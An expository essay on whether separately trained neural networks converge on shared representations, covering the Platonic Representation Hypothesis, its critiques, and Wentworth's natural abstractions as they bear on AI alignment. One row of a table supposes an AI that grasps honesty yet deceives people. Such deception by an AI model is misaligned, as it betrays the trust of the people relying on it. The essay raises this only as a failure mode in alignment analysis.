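# Convergence of learned representations as evidence for realism and for AI alignment

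## What it means for trained models to converge

Representational convergence is a growing similarity in how separately trained neural networks arrange the same inputs. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes these gradually until the program does its task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies how the network should encode a photograph or a word, so two networks with different designs and different random starting weights could in principle end up with encodings that have nothing in common. Researchers often find that the encodings are similar, and some report that the resemblance grows as networks become larger and more capable.

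Some people take this as evidence about the world: if machines with different histories arrive at the same groupings, perhaps the groupings were there to be found. Others take it as good news for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims are the ones people intend, since it is easier to instruct and inspect a machine that works with familiar concepts. Both conclusions lie several steps beyond the finding. (Machine-learning papers also use "alignment" for a match between two models' encodings, which has nothing to do with aims.)

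### From an input to a list of numbers

A network computes in layers. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results on. In an image classifier, early layers may detect edges while later ones respond to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene (Landau and Keren, 2026, *The Concept of Representation in ML*). The outputs of all the units (or "neurons") in a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the paper at the centre of the present debate, defines a representation as a function *f* that assigns such a vector *f(x)* to every input *x*.

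A vector with two entries can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and one with 500 entries is a point in 500-dimensional space. After training, the positions of these points carry information. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, give the example of a language model in which the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" have similar directions and the vector for "truck" has a different one.

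The individual numbers in a representation carry almost no meaning. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers of similar accuracy. One encodes a fluffy Persian cat as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other encodes it as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. It makes no sense to ask whether 0.82 agrees with −0.47. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a sensible comparison has to give the same result when they are shuffled. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists this requirement as invariance to permutations. The axes are arbitrary too. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that one can multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse without changing the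 network's output.

Chance in training determines which of the many equivalent arrangements a network learns. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The network compressed each image into two numbers and reconstructed the image from them, so its representation can be plotted in two dimensions. The digits appeared in different places on the plots from different runs, but the distances between the points were nearly the same across runs.

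### Two dogs and a truck

Hence the usual method: measure the similarity between every pair of inputs inside each model, and compare the two tables of similarities. Such a table is a kernel. The common choice of similarity is the dot product, written

*K(x, y)* = ⟨*f(x)*, *f(y)*⟩,

which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. For vectors of equal length it is largest when they point the same way, and it is zero when they stand at right angles.

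Take three photographs, two of dogs and one of a truck, and two invented models with two neurons each.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First dog | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Second dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Truck | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |

Both coordinates of every photograph differ between the models, and the pair (3, 4) represents a dog in model A but the truck in model B. The similarity between the two dogs is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24 in model A and (−4)·(−3) + 3·4 = 24 in model B. In both models, the first dog and the truck score 0, and the second dog and the truck score 7. The kernels are identical because model B is model A rotated by a quarter turn.

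Suppose a third model, C, keeps model A's coordinates for the first dog and the truck but places the second dog at (5, 0). The two dogs now score 15, while the second dog and the truck score 20. Perhaps the second dog is standing in a street and C's coordinates reflect the background. C's coordinates match A's far more closely than B's do, but no rotation will turn C into A.

Huh and colleagues rely mostly on neighbour overlap, a score that depends only on which inputs lie closest to which. With one neighbour per photograph, A and B agree on all three photographs and score 1. A and C disagree only about the second dog, so they score two out of three, or 0.67. Such scores become hard to interpret with thousands of inputs and vectors of different lengths. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a correction for chance similarity. After this correction, neighbour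 overlap still rises with model size, but scores for the whole kernel mostly do not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may be hiding the wider agreement.

Using a kernel also means choosing which differences to ignore. A kernel ignores rotations and reflections but not a stretch along one axis, even though the next layer could undo that as well. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that distances between examples tend to be similar in networks trained from different starting weights, so a measure that ignored those distances would lose meaningful information. They also prove that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as examples.

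Trained models do behave somewhat like A and B. Moschella and colleagues took about 20,000 English words from FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that learned from different texts to turn words into vectors. They compared each word's two raw vectors by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and got an average of 0.01. Then they picked 300 words at random as anchors and described every word by its similarities to those anchors within its own system. The average cosine between the two descriptions of a word was 0.86. But the sets of nearest words overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 is complete overlap.

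The method also works with different types of input, as long as they can be paired. Given photographs with captions, researchers can build one kernel from the photographs and another from the captions. On their project page, Huh and colleagues give the example that the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar for a text model as pictures of an apple and an orange are for a vision model.

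### Real, natural, familiar

We cannot tell from matching kernels what the encodings are about. In philosophy, a representation must have content, which means it stands for something and can therefore misrepresent it. Landau and Keren cite a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories that define a state's content by what causes it. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. The state could stand for dogs and sometimes misfire, or it could stand for dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never misfire. Two models with the same kernel may share this ambiguity, and their agreement does not resolve it. Landau and Keren think one would have to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

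A realist about a concept holds that it refers to something that exists whether or not anyone thinks about it. Nearly everyone is a realist about planets, and nobody is a realist about unicorns. "Warm" is less clear. Ramidi and Scharp recall Locke's experiment in which a person heats one hand, cools the other and puts both into the same bowl of water. The water feels cold to the heated hand and hot to the cooled one.

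A natural kind is a grouping that reflects divisions in the world, not just the interests of the people classifying it. Gold is a standard example because all samples share an atomic structure that explains much of how they behave. Weeds are usually given as a counterexample, since they are grouped together because gardeners do not want them. Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. An old image is that nature has joints and a good classification carves at them. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this image underlies much of the optimism about convergence, and doubts that it is right.

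A concept is human-compatible if people can understand it and it sorts cases nearly as they do, so that they can use it to state what they want from a machine and check whether they are getting it. "Weed" is clearly human-compatible, but a summary of the atmosphere in 400 interlocking numbers might not be, even if it tracks something real.

### From agreement to alignment

Ramidi and Scharp survey comparisons between models of text, images and sound, as well as brain recordings. They complain that people conflate several claims about convergence, and they distinguish five. The first five rows below give their claims and the dependencies they identify. The last two rows give the additional claims that an argument about alignment needs.

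| Claim | What it presupposes | How it could fail even so |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models share structure | – | The measured similarity comes from the method of measuring |
| The shared structure is growing | Shared structure | Agreement has levelled off |
| The shared structure is accurate | Shared structure | The models have the same mistake in common |
| Its accuracy is growing | Accuracy | New models are no more accurate than old ones |
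| It captures fundamental reality | Accuracy | It is accurate about things that are not fundamental |
| The shared concepts are human-compatible | Shared structure | The models group things in a way people cannot follow |
| Having these concepts makes an AI's aims safer | Human-compatible concepts | The AI has the concept of honesty and deceives people anyway |

Each claim in the table can be false even if everything it presupposes is true, so a result that strongly supports the first claim may provide very little support for the last. For example, if shared structure has an 80% chance of being true, human-compatibility has an 80% chance given shared structure, and safer aims have an 80% chance given both, then the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

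The claim that models increasingly agree and the claim that they are becoming more accurate are independent of each other. If every developer trained on the same flawed collection of captions, their models might become steadily more alike without getting any closer to the truth. Two models that already agree could also improve in step, becoming more accurate without any increase in agreement.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that shared structure exists, reject the claim about fundamental reality, and take no position on the claims in between. One of their reasons is that representations can share structure even when the thing represented doesn't exist. In a model of English, the vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster", and the vector for the Portuguese word lies near those for "serpente" and "monstro". They also note that a day can be twice as hot as the day before in Celsius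 (5° to 10°) but not in Fahrenheit (41° to 50°), though the weather is the same.

They attribute all five claims to Huh and colleagues, which seems a little unfair. The Huh and colleagues paper invokes Plato's cave and compares its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful sciences come ever closer to the truth. But it says the models approach a shared *statistical model* of reality, and a footnote allows the underlying "events" to be merely labels that link observations. A reader can accept that much and remain agnostic about what is fundamental. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus, even among researchers who take the hypothesis seriously, on what the representations are converging to.

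Human-compatibility requires only that the models share structure, which need not be accurate or fundamental. "Dragon" is a fully human-compatible concept even though dragons don't exist. Anyone who cares about convergence only for alignment can therefore set aside much of the metaphysics. But they still need future systems to keep the shared concepts, because the systems that worry them most are more capable than any that researchers have measured. Convergence on the most accurate account of the world could even hurt alignment. If people cannot follow that account, a machine that reached it would no longer share human concepts.

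The best-known form of the alignment argument comes from Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. If a wide range of systems reliably learn the concepts that people use, and if human values are about those concepts, then building an AI with acceptable aims becomes much simpler. Wentworth rightly treats human-compatibility, the claim that systems learn the concepts people use, as an empirical claim separate from the claim that different systems converge. Even if a system shares our concepts, that does not determine its aims. The research note *Convergence of abstractions* describes one way to use a shared concept, which is to find where a model represents human values and build a system that takes that representation as its target. The note calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

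There are three main views of why the models agree. Huh and colleagues hold that networks trained on enough data and tasks approach the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. Wentworth holds that the physical world itself supplies compact summaries of its parts, which people already use as concepts and many kinds of machines would also learn. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* likens shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, in that similar pressures and surroundings produce a real resemblance that may not survive a change in either.

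## The case that models are approaching one model of reality

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In their illustration, Z is the real world. A camera turns some part of Z into a photograph, X, and a person describes the same part in a sentence, Y. A vision model learns only from data like X, and a language model only from data like Y. If the two models still arrange their inputs in similar ways, the obvious thing they have in common is Z.

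Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) traces the idea to early 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, when Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student at MIT, began meeting Phillip Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss what happens inside networks as they get bigger. Agreement between models trained on the same dataset may only reflect the quirks of that dataset. That explanation is less plausible if the models learned from different datasets, and even less plausible if one learned from images and the other from text, since a file-compression pattern in a photograph has no counterpart in a sentence. Agreement between vision and language models is therefore the strongest evidence for the idea.

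### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 image models on 19 classification tasks, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured neighbour overlap within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs of places. Overlap was higher among the more capable models than among the weaker ones.

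However, 49 of the 78 models were small networks of a single design, ResNet-18, that differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, a newer design, in sizes up to "giant". The weak models' representations may have differed partly because their training images varied so much. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of ability.

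For the comparison with language, the team used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models (eleven, by Quanta Magazine's count) came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers that had learned in five different ways:

- sorting photographs into the categories of a large labelled collection, ImageNet-21K
- filling in hidden patches of an image (MAE)
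- learning from photographs without labels (DINOv2)
- matching pictures to captions (CLIP)
- matching pictures to captions, with further training on classification afterwards

They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Since nobody knew which layers should match, they compared every layer of the vision model with every layer of the language model and kept the highest score. They rated each language model by how well it predicted a large sample of web text.

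The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger vision models also matched the language models better. CLIP scored higher than the others, as one would expect of a model that had learned from captions, and lost some of this advantage after the further training on classification. The top score was 0.16. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 of their ten neighbours by chance, and these shared about 1.6. (Picking the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat.)

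Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a high score. The remaining gap could be noise, or the models could differ in important ways. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the score shrinks sharply on collections of millions of items and that the upward trend levels off with newer language models.

Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Huh and colleagues expected this if the models were approaching an accurate picture of the world. But bigger language models tend to improve at most things together, so the correlation is only weak evidence of a specific link between matching a vision model and doing well at mathematics.

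The result also depends on the choice of score. The team first tried CKA, which compares whole kernels, and saw only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They switched to neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is a reasonable practical choice, but Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis in its ideal form requires agreement on all distances, and neighbour overlap tests something much weaker.

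### Three pressures

Why would networks converge at all? Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons.

One reason to expect convergence is that fewer solutions work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to tell bananas from strawberries can rely on either colour or shape. If it must also tell strawberries from cherries, colour is no longer enough, and if it must tell ripe strawberries from unripe ones, shape is not enough either. Each additional task rules out some encodings. Predicting the next word involves a great many tasks, since the text may be a recipe, a proof or a weather report. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. Cao and Yamins make a similar claim in writing about models of the brain, that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones, and call it the contravariance principle.

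Greater capacity is another possible reason for convergence. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both learn it, while two small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations instead. This explanation holds only if there is one best representation, or at least if the best representations for different training objectives are similar.

Greater capacity could also make networks' representations less alike, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways, including very convoluted ones. Huh and colleagues therefore appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple fits, which they suppose gets stronger as networks grow. This bias comes partly from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add, and partly from the training procedure itself.

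The argument from many tasks seems the most persuasive of these, but it constrains what information a representation contains more than how the representation arranges it. Adding tasks would not stop a network from stretching one axis of a layer and undoing the stretch in the next, which changes the kernel but not the network's outputs. Simplicity bias might prevent this if the unstretched version counts as simpler, but then we need to know which arrangements training tends to produce.

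### Raincoats, umbrellas and parasols

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument in which different types of data lead to exactly the same kernel. They present this kernel as one candidate for what the models are approaching, and say that other assumptions could lead to different candidates.

The argument starts with an idealized world that consists of a sequence of separate events. A sensor records each event as an observation, and no two events produce the same observation. Photographs could be one set of observations and words another.

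Now consider which events occur close together in time. Let *P(a, b)* be the probability that a pair of observations drawn from the same short window consists of *a* and *b*, and let *P(a)* be the overall frequency of *a*. The pointwise mutual information of the two is

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P(a, b)* / (*P(a)* *P(b)*) ].

The denominator is how often the pair would occur if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore positive for things that occur together more often than that, zero for unrelated things and negative for things that occur together less often. Suppose *a* is a raincoat, with probability 0.2, and *b* is an umbrella, with probability 0.1. If they were unrelated, they would make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of all pairs. If they actually make up 0.08, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39.

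A contrastive learner is a network that learns by telling genuine pairs, taken from the same window, from pairs put together at random. Suppose it sees 10,000 of each. Raincoat and umbrella make up 800 of the genuine pairs and 200 of the random ones. On meeting this pair, then, the best it can do is to give odds of 4 to 1 that the pair is genuine. The logarithm of these odds is ln 4, which is the PMI. (If genuine pairs were more common than random ones in training, every score would shift by the same constant.)

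The learner has to compute its score as the dot product of two vectors, ⟨*f(a)*, *f(b)*⟩. These dot products are the entries of its kernel. So a contrastive learner that reaches its optimum has the kernel

⟨*f(a)*, *f(b)*⟩ = PMI(*a*, *b*) + constant.

Not every table of numbers has vectors with the required dot products. Huh and colleagues prove that such vectors exist if each event tends strongly enough to recur near itself and the PMI values for different events fall in a narrow band at or below zero. The PMI of the raincoat and umbrella, 1.39, is outside that band. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Huh and colleagues call it "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed.

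The last step uses the one-to-one assumption. If every event has exactly one photograph and one word, then the photographs of a raincoat and an umbrella occur together as often as the two words do, and as often as the two events do. Equal probabilities give equal PMI, so the two learners end up with the same kernel apart from a constant, even though neither has seen the other's data.

Suppose we add parasols, which have a probability of 0.3 and occur with raincoats in only 0.02 of all pairs. A photograph can distinguish a parasol from an umbrella, but suppose the people writing the text use "umbrella" for both.

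| Pair | Observed together | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: raincoat and umbrella | 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Photographs: raincoat and parasol | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | ln ⅓ ≈ −1.10 |
| Words: "raincoat" and "umbrella" | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 |

The vision model places raincoats close to umbrellas and far from parasols. The language model has a single word for both umbrellas and parasols, and gives it a similarity to raincoats of 0.22, just above chance. Both models have learned their own data perfectly, so more data of the same kind or a larger network would not make them agree. The argument for convergence depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption, which real captions routinely violate.

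The argument also covers only certain contrastive learners. The language models in the experiments learned by predicting text, and most of the vision models were not contrastive learners of this kind either. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive training also picks up co-occurrence. But even contrastive learners need not end up with the same kernel. In a simplified setting, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners with different contrastive objectives will, given enough data, rank distances in the same order but disagree about their sizes. Such learners would have the same nearest neighbours, which fits the choice of neighbour overlap as a measure, but this is weaker agreement than the hypothesis claims.

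Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occur within four pixels of one another in a collection of small photographs, computed the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with a high PMI lay close together. For language, they put 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took the distances between the colours from two text models. They compared these arrangements with CIELAB, a colour chart designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. All the arrangements were roughly the same, including the one from photographs, which was made by counting how often colours occur together, without a neural network.

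This is the most attractive evidence in the paper because it ties the agreement to a specific statistic. But CIELAB describes human colour vision, people chose the words, and cameras record colour for human eyes, so the common source may be people rather than the world they look at.

### What the authors concede

The first limitation Huh and colleagues discuss is that images and text can carry different information. Words cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech" (a reviewer's example). For such cases they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models agree only as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of each model allow.

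They ran a first test of this on photographs with very long descriptions. A language model shortened the descriptions to various lengths, and the text and vision models matched better when the descriptions were longer, as the cap predicts. But the cap also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since one can attribute any low score to missing information. The cap can be tested only where someone can vary or measure the shared information independently, as with these descriptions.

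Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the four authors and co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, but most of what we encounter is hard to translate, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Isola replied that science looks for universals, and that cases of agreement explain more than disagreements. This fairly describes what makes a theory interesting, but it is a poor reason to discount the disagreements when deciding whether the theory is true.

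The score also depends on how researchers prompt the language model. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), prompting a text model for sensory detail could raise its neighbour overlap with a vision model. For a caption about food, the model added likely toppings, and the caption's neighbours became other dishes. For some other captions, the visual prompt led to irrelevant associations and the overlap fell. A low score may therefore understate what a language model has learned about how things look.

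Specialist systems may not converge either. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may share little, and each might do best with a shortcut that is useless for other tasks. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language. They also note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

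*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the search for convergence to systems that predict the results of actions, using five simulated control tasks. Predictors built on different vision models became more similar in internal structure during training, and parts of one good predictor could replace parts of another. The similarity was strongest among transformers, while a predictor built on ResNet, an older design, remained dissimilar to the others. The paper presents its reference model as a practical standard for comparison and says it does not prove that the predictors recover physical laws.

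### A proof from the noise in training

The three pressures leave a problem unsolved, because a representation is still free to have an axis stretched without affecting any task. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows how training can remove this freedom.

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program takes a few examples at random, calculates how changing each weight would affect the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. The adjustments are noisy because each small sample differs from the last. Ziyin and Chuang study networks made only of linear layers, placed between fixed transformations that represent the rest of a larger system. They use a standard approximation to SGD to prove that every layer of one such network ends up with the same kernel as every layer of another, apart from scale. This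 holds even if the two networks have different depths and widths and receive the same data in different encodings.

A small example shows the mechanism. Two networks, each with one hidden layer, must output a pair of unrelated numbers, (*x*₁, *x*₂). The two numbers have equal variance, and their target values have equal noise. Network A receives (4*x*₁, *x*₂) as input, and network B receives (*x*₁, *x*₂). A could do the task perfectly with (4*x*₁, *x*₂), (*x*₁, *x*₂) or (*x*₁, 50*x*₂) in its hidden layer, because its output layer can rescale each number.

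The noise in training breaks the tie. If the hidden layer encodes a number with small values, the output layer needs large weights to restore it, and these weights magnify the error signal sent back to the first layer. Large hidden values instead make the adjustments to the output layer larger. SGD drifts towards the point where the adjustments are smallest overall. The best compromise is the same for both numbers, so the hidden layers of A and B both end up proportional to (*x*₁, *x*₂).

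With a small weight decay penalty and no noise, A's hidden layer instead settles at (2*x*₁, *x*₂) and B's at (*x*₁, *x*₂), so their kernels differ. Huh and colleagues mention weight decay as a possible source of the simplicity bias that makes networks converge, but in these linear networks it produces different representations.

Ziyin and Chuang stress that none of the three pressures produces their result. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so no solution's function is simpler or needs more capacity than another's. They add that, besides weight decay, the agreement also fails if each network's data contain relevant features that the other's lack, or if the networks get the same inputs but differently encoded target answers.

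The theorem shows that networks with different designs and inputs can agree perfectly in their representations, but it is less useful as evidence about reality. The two encodings must be invertible, so that neither loses information, which is the one-to-one assumption again. Both networks must also be trained to give the same answers. And the agreement comes from a peculiarity of SGD, so a learner trained by another method could learn the same data but represent it differently.

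*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* defends a looser form of convergence. In this account, each object has a few attributes out of a long list, and a model represents the object by adding up vectors for those attributes. Models agree on which objects have which attributes, but they differ in the vectors they use and in how much weight they give each attribute, and scarce data adds noise.

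Three findings support the account. Sparse autoencoders break a representation into a small number of active features, and these features often matched across models better than the original representations did. The match also improved consistently when the researchers subtracted each model's average representation and rescaled. And text models' representations matched better for common words than for rare ones, as expected if some of the mismatch is noise. On this view, two strong models will give an object the same near neighbours, which share many attributes with it, but may still differ in overall layout. The researchers therefore defend agreement on neighbourhoods but no longer claim the identical kernels of the raincoat argument.

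### A model of the statistics, or of reality

On a modest reading of the hypothesis, capable networks approach the same model of the statistics behind their data, meaning which things tend to occur together. On a strong reading, they approach reality itself, and the groupings they share exist in the world. Huh and colleagues suggest the strong reading when they write of "the actual world outside the cave", but they define the target as the joint distribution over the events that generate the data, which fits the modest reading.

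Their derivation does not quite reach even the joint distribution, which would include the order in which events happen. PMI depends on whether two events fall within the same window, regardless of which comes first. If our world ran backwards, so that thunder came before lightning, the kernel would be the same. A learner whose kernel matched PMI exactly could tell from it that thunder and lightning go together, but not which comes first. The kernel also leaves out how often three events occur together, which can differ between two worlds even when every pair occurs equally often in both.

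The strong reading also faces Fodor's problem, since matching kernels do not settle what an internal state stands for. Landau and Keren argue that a metaphysical hypothesis has to address this. That seems right for the strong reading but too demanding for the modest one, because two models can encode the same co-occurrences whatever their states are about. The strong reading would also need some reason to think that predictive success indicates truth, a point on which Putnam and Boyd disagreed with Laudan. It would further need a reason to think that the statistics determine a single set of underlying variables, which is a question of identifiability.

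The practical consequences that Huh and colleagues draw depend only on the modest reading. If images and text lead to the same representation, training on images should help language models and training on text should help vision models. Translating between types of data should require few or no paired examples. Larger models should make fewer false statements, provided their training data are varied enough and lose little information about the world.

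## The case that the world supplies concepts any capable learner will use

Huh and colleagues start from trained networks and infer something about the world behind them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reasons in the other direction. He starts from how physical systems affect one another and predicts which concepts a learner will form. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides his view into three claims:

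- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, we need only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. An electrical engineer can likewise ignore the molecules in a resistor and use the rule that voltage equals current times resistance. Summaries like these also help with predictions far ahead in time. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions and speeds grow until nobody can predict where any ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the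 volume of the box stay the same, so we can still use them in a long-range forecast.

The case for convergence rests on the first claim. If noise and chaos destroy most information as it travels, no distant learner can use the lost information, whatever its goals. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movement of each cat hair has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal, and they would matter just as much to an animal with quite different aims.

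A learner can still lack some of these concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but could learn it from a few examples. Wentworth also expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and one could define endlessly many mixtures of the two, such as the speed plus a third of the temperature. If learners chose freely among such mixtures, their concepts would vary continuously and be difficult to translate. The hypothesis is that nearly all learners that track these properties will use speed and temperature as separate concepts.

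The evidence so far is suggestive. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them, so their learning tells us little about other kinds of mind. In an early simulation, Wentworth compared two distant regions of a randomly wired network, each with 110 variables. The information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, which fits the first claim. The simulation could not test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

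### Two conditions on a hidden variable

Two people can make exactly the same predictions but explain them in quite different ways, a problem usually associated with the philosopher Willard Quine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between two such people is still guaranteed.

Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a model that assigns the same probabilities to what they will observe. Each model also uses a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly, to explain the observations. Alice's latent variable, Λ_A, may be completely different from Bob's, Λ_B.

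The mediation condition requires a latent variable to account for everything that the two parts have to do with each other. Once we know its value, learning *X*₁ gives no further help in predicting *X*₂:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The redundancy condition requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable. There must be two functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, such that

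Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* illustrates redundancy with pencils. Someone who does not know that pencils are usually wood with a graphite core can learn this from any of a great many pencils.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in a distant chunk. Mediation requires the latent to include enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can include. A full record of both chunks would satisfy only mediation, and a constant would satisfy only redundancy.

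### Why Bob's variable contains Alice's

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. For the exact case, suppose Bob's variable Λ_B satisfies mediation, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ_B, and Alice's variable Λ_A satisfies redundancy, so Λ_A = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) must also be independent given Λ_B. Since both equal Λ_A, Λ_A is independent of itself given Λ_B, which is possible only if it does not vary. Λ_A therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ_B, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

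If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, provided that Bob makes the same predictions and his variable satisfies mediation. Alice can know this without ever seeing Bob's model. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so the two differ only in labelling.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for all the dependence between the two. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it can be computed from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

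The same example shows that the guarantee is modest. If Bob stores *X*₁, Alice's concept can be computed from what he stores, but he need not use it in any sense. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect more than this from real learners. A learner that can carry only limited information from one observation to the prediction of another should keep the smallest variable that suffices, and a natural latent, where one exists, is that variable. A learner that must handle missing or faulty inputs should track what it can recover from any of them, and the natural latent is the largest such variable. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a theorem about what training produces.

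### Two thousand tosses of a coin

In practice both conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after seeing one part of the world, or the larger of the two figures if the parts differ. The mediation error is the information the two parts still share once we know the latent variable. If these errors are ε_red and ε_med, then Bob's variable leaves at most

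ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability *p* of landing heads, and all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then 1,000 more. The two batches are related, since 900 heads in the first make about 900 likely in the second. But once *p* is known, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so *p* satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch alone also gives a good estimate of *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000), which is at most about 0.016.

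However, the bias does not strictly satisfy the redundancy condition, because no batch can determine all of its infinitely many decimal places. Wentworth and Lorell therefore calculate the errors for a simpler variable, the side that came up more often in the first batch. That side can nearly always be identified from the second batch, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Given the bias, the uncertainty about that side can then be at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

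Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A coin with *p* = 0.8 has almost none, while a coin with *p* = 0.5 has about one bit, as much as if we knew nothing. So even when the average error is small, a concept can translate almost perfectly in ordinary cases and fail completely in borderline ones.

The winning side does not satisfy mediation, since batches with 550 and 900 heads have the same winner but suggest very different second batches. One compromise is to round the bias, perhaps to the nearest tenth. Finer rounding keeps more of what the batches share, but makes the two batches more likely to give different rounded values. So even in this very favourable example, someone has to choose how much of each error to accept.

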